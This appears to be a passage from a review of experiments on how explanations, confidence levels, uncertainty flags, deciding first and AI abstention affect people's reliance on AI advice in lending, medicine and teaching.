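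The kind of explanation may matter. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people judge eight loan requests online. Explanations that listed the most important facts about the applicant did not improve accuracy compared with the other kinds of help. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the AI to give the opposite answer, improved accuracy and made people rely more on the AI when it was right, although people found them harder to understand. Participants in the study by He and colleagues also saw counterfactuals, among other explanations, but did not become significantly more accurate.

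An explanation helps someone spot an AI error only if it gives them something to check. "Denied mainly because of high debt" could accompany a wrong denial as easily as a right one. In Lu's lending experiment, evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons overrode it more selectively, and reasons that contradicted each other were the best sign of an error. Mishra and colleagues cite another study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance on wrong answers in particular. People would lose that clue if a language model wrote smooth, consistent explanations for its mistakes.

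### Confidence levels and warning flags

A confidence level, unlike most explanations, estimates how likely a piece of advice is to be right. For a yes-or-no decision, it gives the same information as a risk score, since a 74% chance of repayment means 74% confidence that the borrower will repay. Confidence levels can help experts tell right advice from wrong only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

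*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six additions to an AI's advice. Its 108 participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone, then with the advice, and finally with one of the additions. The 18 people who saw the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own likely performance became significantly more accurate. Questions from the AI meant to make people reflect on its advice had no detectable effect on accuracy.

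The result is weak evidence that confidence levels help people spot errors. The AI was right in about 78% of decisions, so people could have become more accurate by following it more. Advice alone had already swayed them considerably. Across all the groups, people abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right. The groups were also small, and the paper is inconsistent about whether written or visual explanations improved accuracy.

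In Cau and Spano's experiment, people relied more on the AI when its confidence was high, and found the task less demanding. Relying more on a confident AI is sensible if high confidence usually means it is right, but it also makes people more likely to follow the AI when it is confidently wrong. Cau and Spano also describe a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which people trusted an AI more when it was more confident, with no evidence that they became more accurate. The loan specialists in the previous section also gained little from seeing exact scores.

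A simpler design shows a warning flag when the AI is uncertain and nothing otherwise. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse this design for consumer lending under British law. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of repayment. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. A lender that flags every application with H of at least 0.9 will flag those with a repayment probability between about 32% and 68%. That range suits a lender that approves anyone above 50%. A bank that lends only above 80% would not flag its closest decisions, because H is just 0.72 when p is 80%.

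Flags can also affect some groups more than others. Members of a group that lenders have often excluded tend to have thinner credit records, so the model will be less certain about them. If it flagged 30% of applicants from that group and 10% of everyone else, a reliable borrower from the group could be three times as likely to face a slower review that depends more on the individual officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination even though the rule never mentions the group.

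They see the same risk in withholding uncertain predictions, but consider flags legally preferable because the officer can still see the prediction. Their argument concerns a hypothetical lender, and they leave open whether flags would improve decisions. A second look could help applicants with thin records if the officer asks for the missing facts, but it would harm them if it only added delay or gave the officer's prejudices more influence.

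### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive response and makes a person think. A hospital could require a nurse to enter her own triage level before the software's recommendation appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with lay participants, who changed the ingredients of a meal to reduce its carbohydrates with help from a simulated AI. According to He and colleagues, the forcing steps reduced over-reliance. Cau and Spano report that participants who enjoy demanding thinking generally performed better than others, but even they liked and trusted the forcing designs less than plain explanations.

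A newer experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), isolates the order of judgement and advice more closely. It randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to decide before seeing the AI's advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both matched the choices of an expert panel.

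In one scenario, a student rarely volunteered in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading advice was to treat the student as disengaged and call on students at random. Someone who reads this advice before forming a view may see the silence as the problem and give the notes little weight, while someone who already has a view can compare the advice with it.

| | Decided first | Saw advice first |
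|---|---|---|
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Both groups followed good advice about equally often, but people who decided before seeing the advice copied bad advice much less. They followed good advice more often than bad by about 39 percentage points, compared with about 19 for people who saw the advice first, so they were better at telling good advice from bad and not just more sceptical. When the advice was misleading, they were about as accurate as people without AI, while people who saw the advice first were less accurate than people without AI.

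Half of the advice was misleading, far more than in most real systems. At the observed rates, deciding first would improve overall accuracy if the AI were wrong in more than about 6% of cases. But the amount of good advice lost by deciding first is uncertain, and a loss of roughly 12 points is within the margin of error. If the true loss were 5 points, deciding first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

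The people who decided first also answered an extra set of questions before the advice appeared, so the benefit may not come from the order alone. The study was not preregistered, and the correct answers it used were the panel's opinions. Yan does not claim the result would carry over to a real classroom.

Experienced professionals might respond differently because they have firmer opinions, which could protect them from bad advice but also make them reject more good advice. The 223 dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment all decided first, and they corrected only 10% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Based on Yan's figures, the trainee teachers corrected at least 36% of theirs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a hospital whose specialists already ignore the AI has less to gain from making them answer first.

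Making an independent judgement first is also not enough by itself. In a loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, but explanations still led people to abandon most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

Making an independent judgement first also takes time, because the expert has to assess every case before the AI can help. A radiologist may still find the extra time worthwhile, because mock jurors in Bernstein's study were more lenient towards a radiologist who had looked at the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

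### Withholding some of the advice

An AI can also abstain, giving no advice on some cases. If it withholds the advice most likely to be wrong, people have fewer errors to catch. Abstaining may also change how people treat the advice they do receive.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested this second effect in a personal finance experiment. The analysis covers 455 people who each made eight decisions with an AI. For some of them, the AI withheld its advice on two decisions. The researchers told participants that the AI gave recommendations when its input was likely to help, but they chose the two decisions at random. Everyone then received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's choice.

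Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the other 340, it was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers call the people in the first group experts, but these people were not finance professionals, and their actual accuracy did not explain the effect.

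The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. An exploratory analysis suggests that abstention also improved these participants' final answers. Because all the advice in the experiment was sound, the results show that abstention can reduce under-reliance, but not whether people became better at rejecting bad advice.

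In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour and others recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, an AI estimated the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the clinician decided whether to treat each condition. One group saw every prediction, including the wrong ones, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction.

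The results below cover the conditions that the AI usually got wrong:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped the rise in unneeded treatments but not the rise in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the remaining predictions may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may have helped, but the experienced group also included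 more physicians and more older clinicians.

The test favoured abstention because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. They could hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions they hid were right. A real system has to decide what to withhold using something like its own confidence. A calibrated model that gives whichever yes-or-no answer it rates as more likely is right at least half the time, even on the cases where it is least sure, so withholding advice on those cases would discard at least as much right advice as wrong. That makes sense only where experts do better without the advice, as Agarwal and colleagues found for radiologists when the AI's prediction was uncertain.
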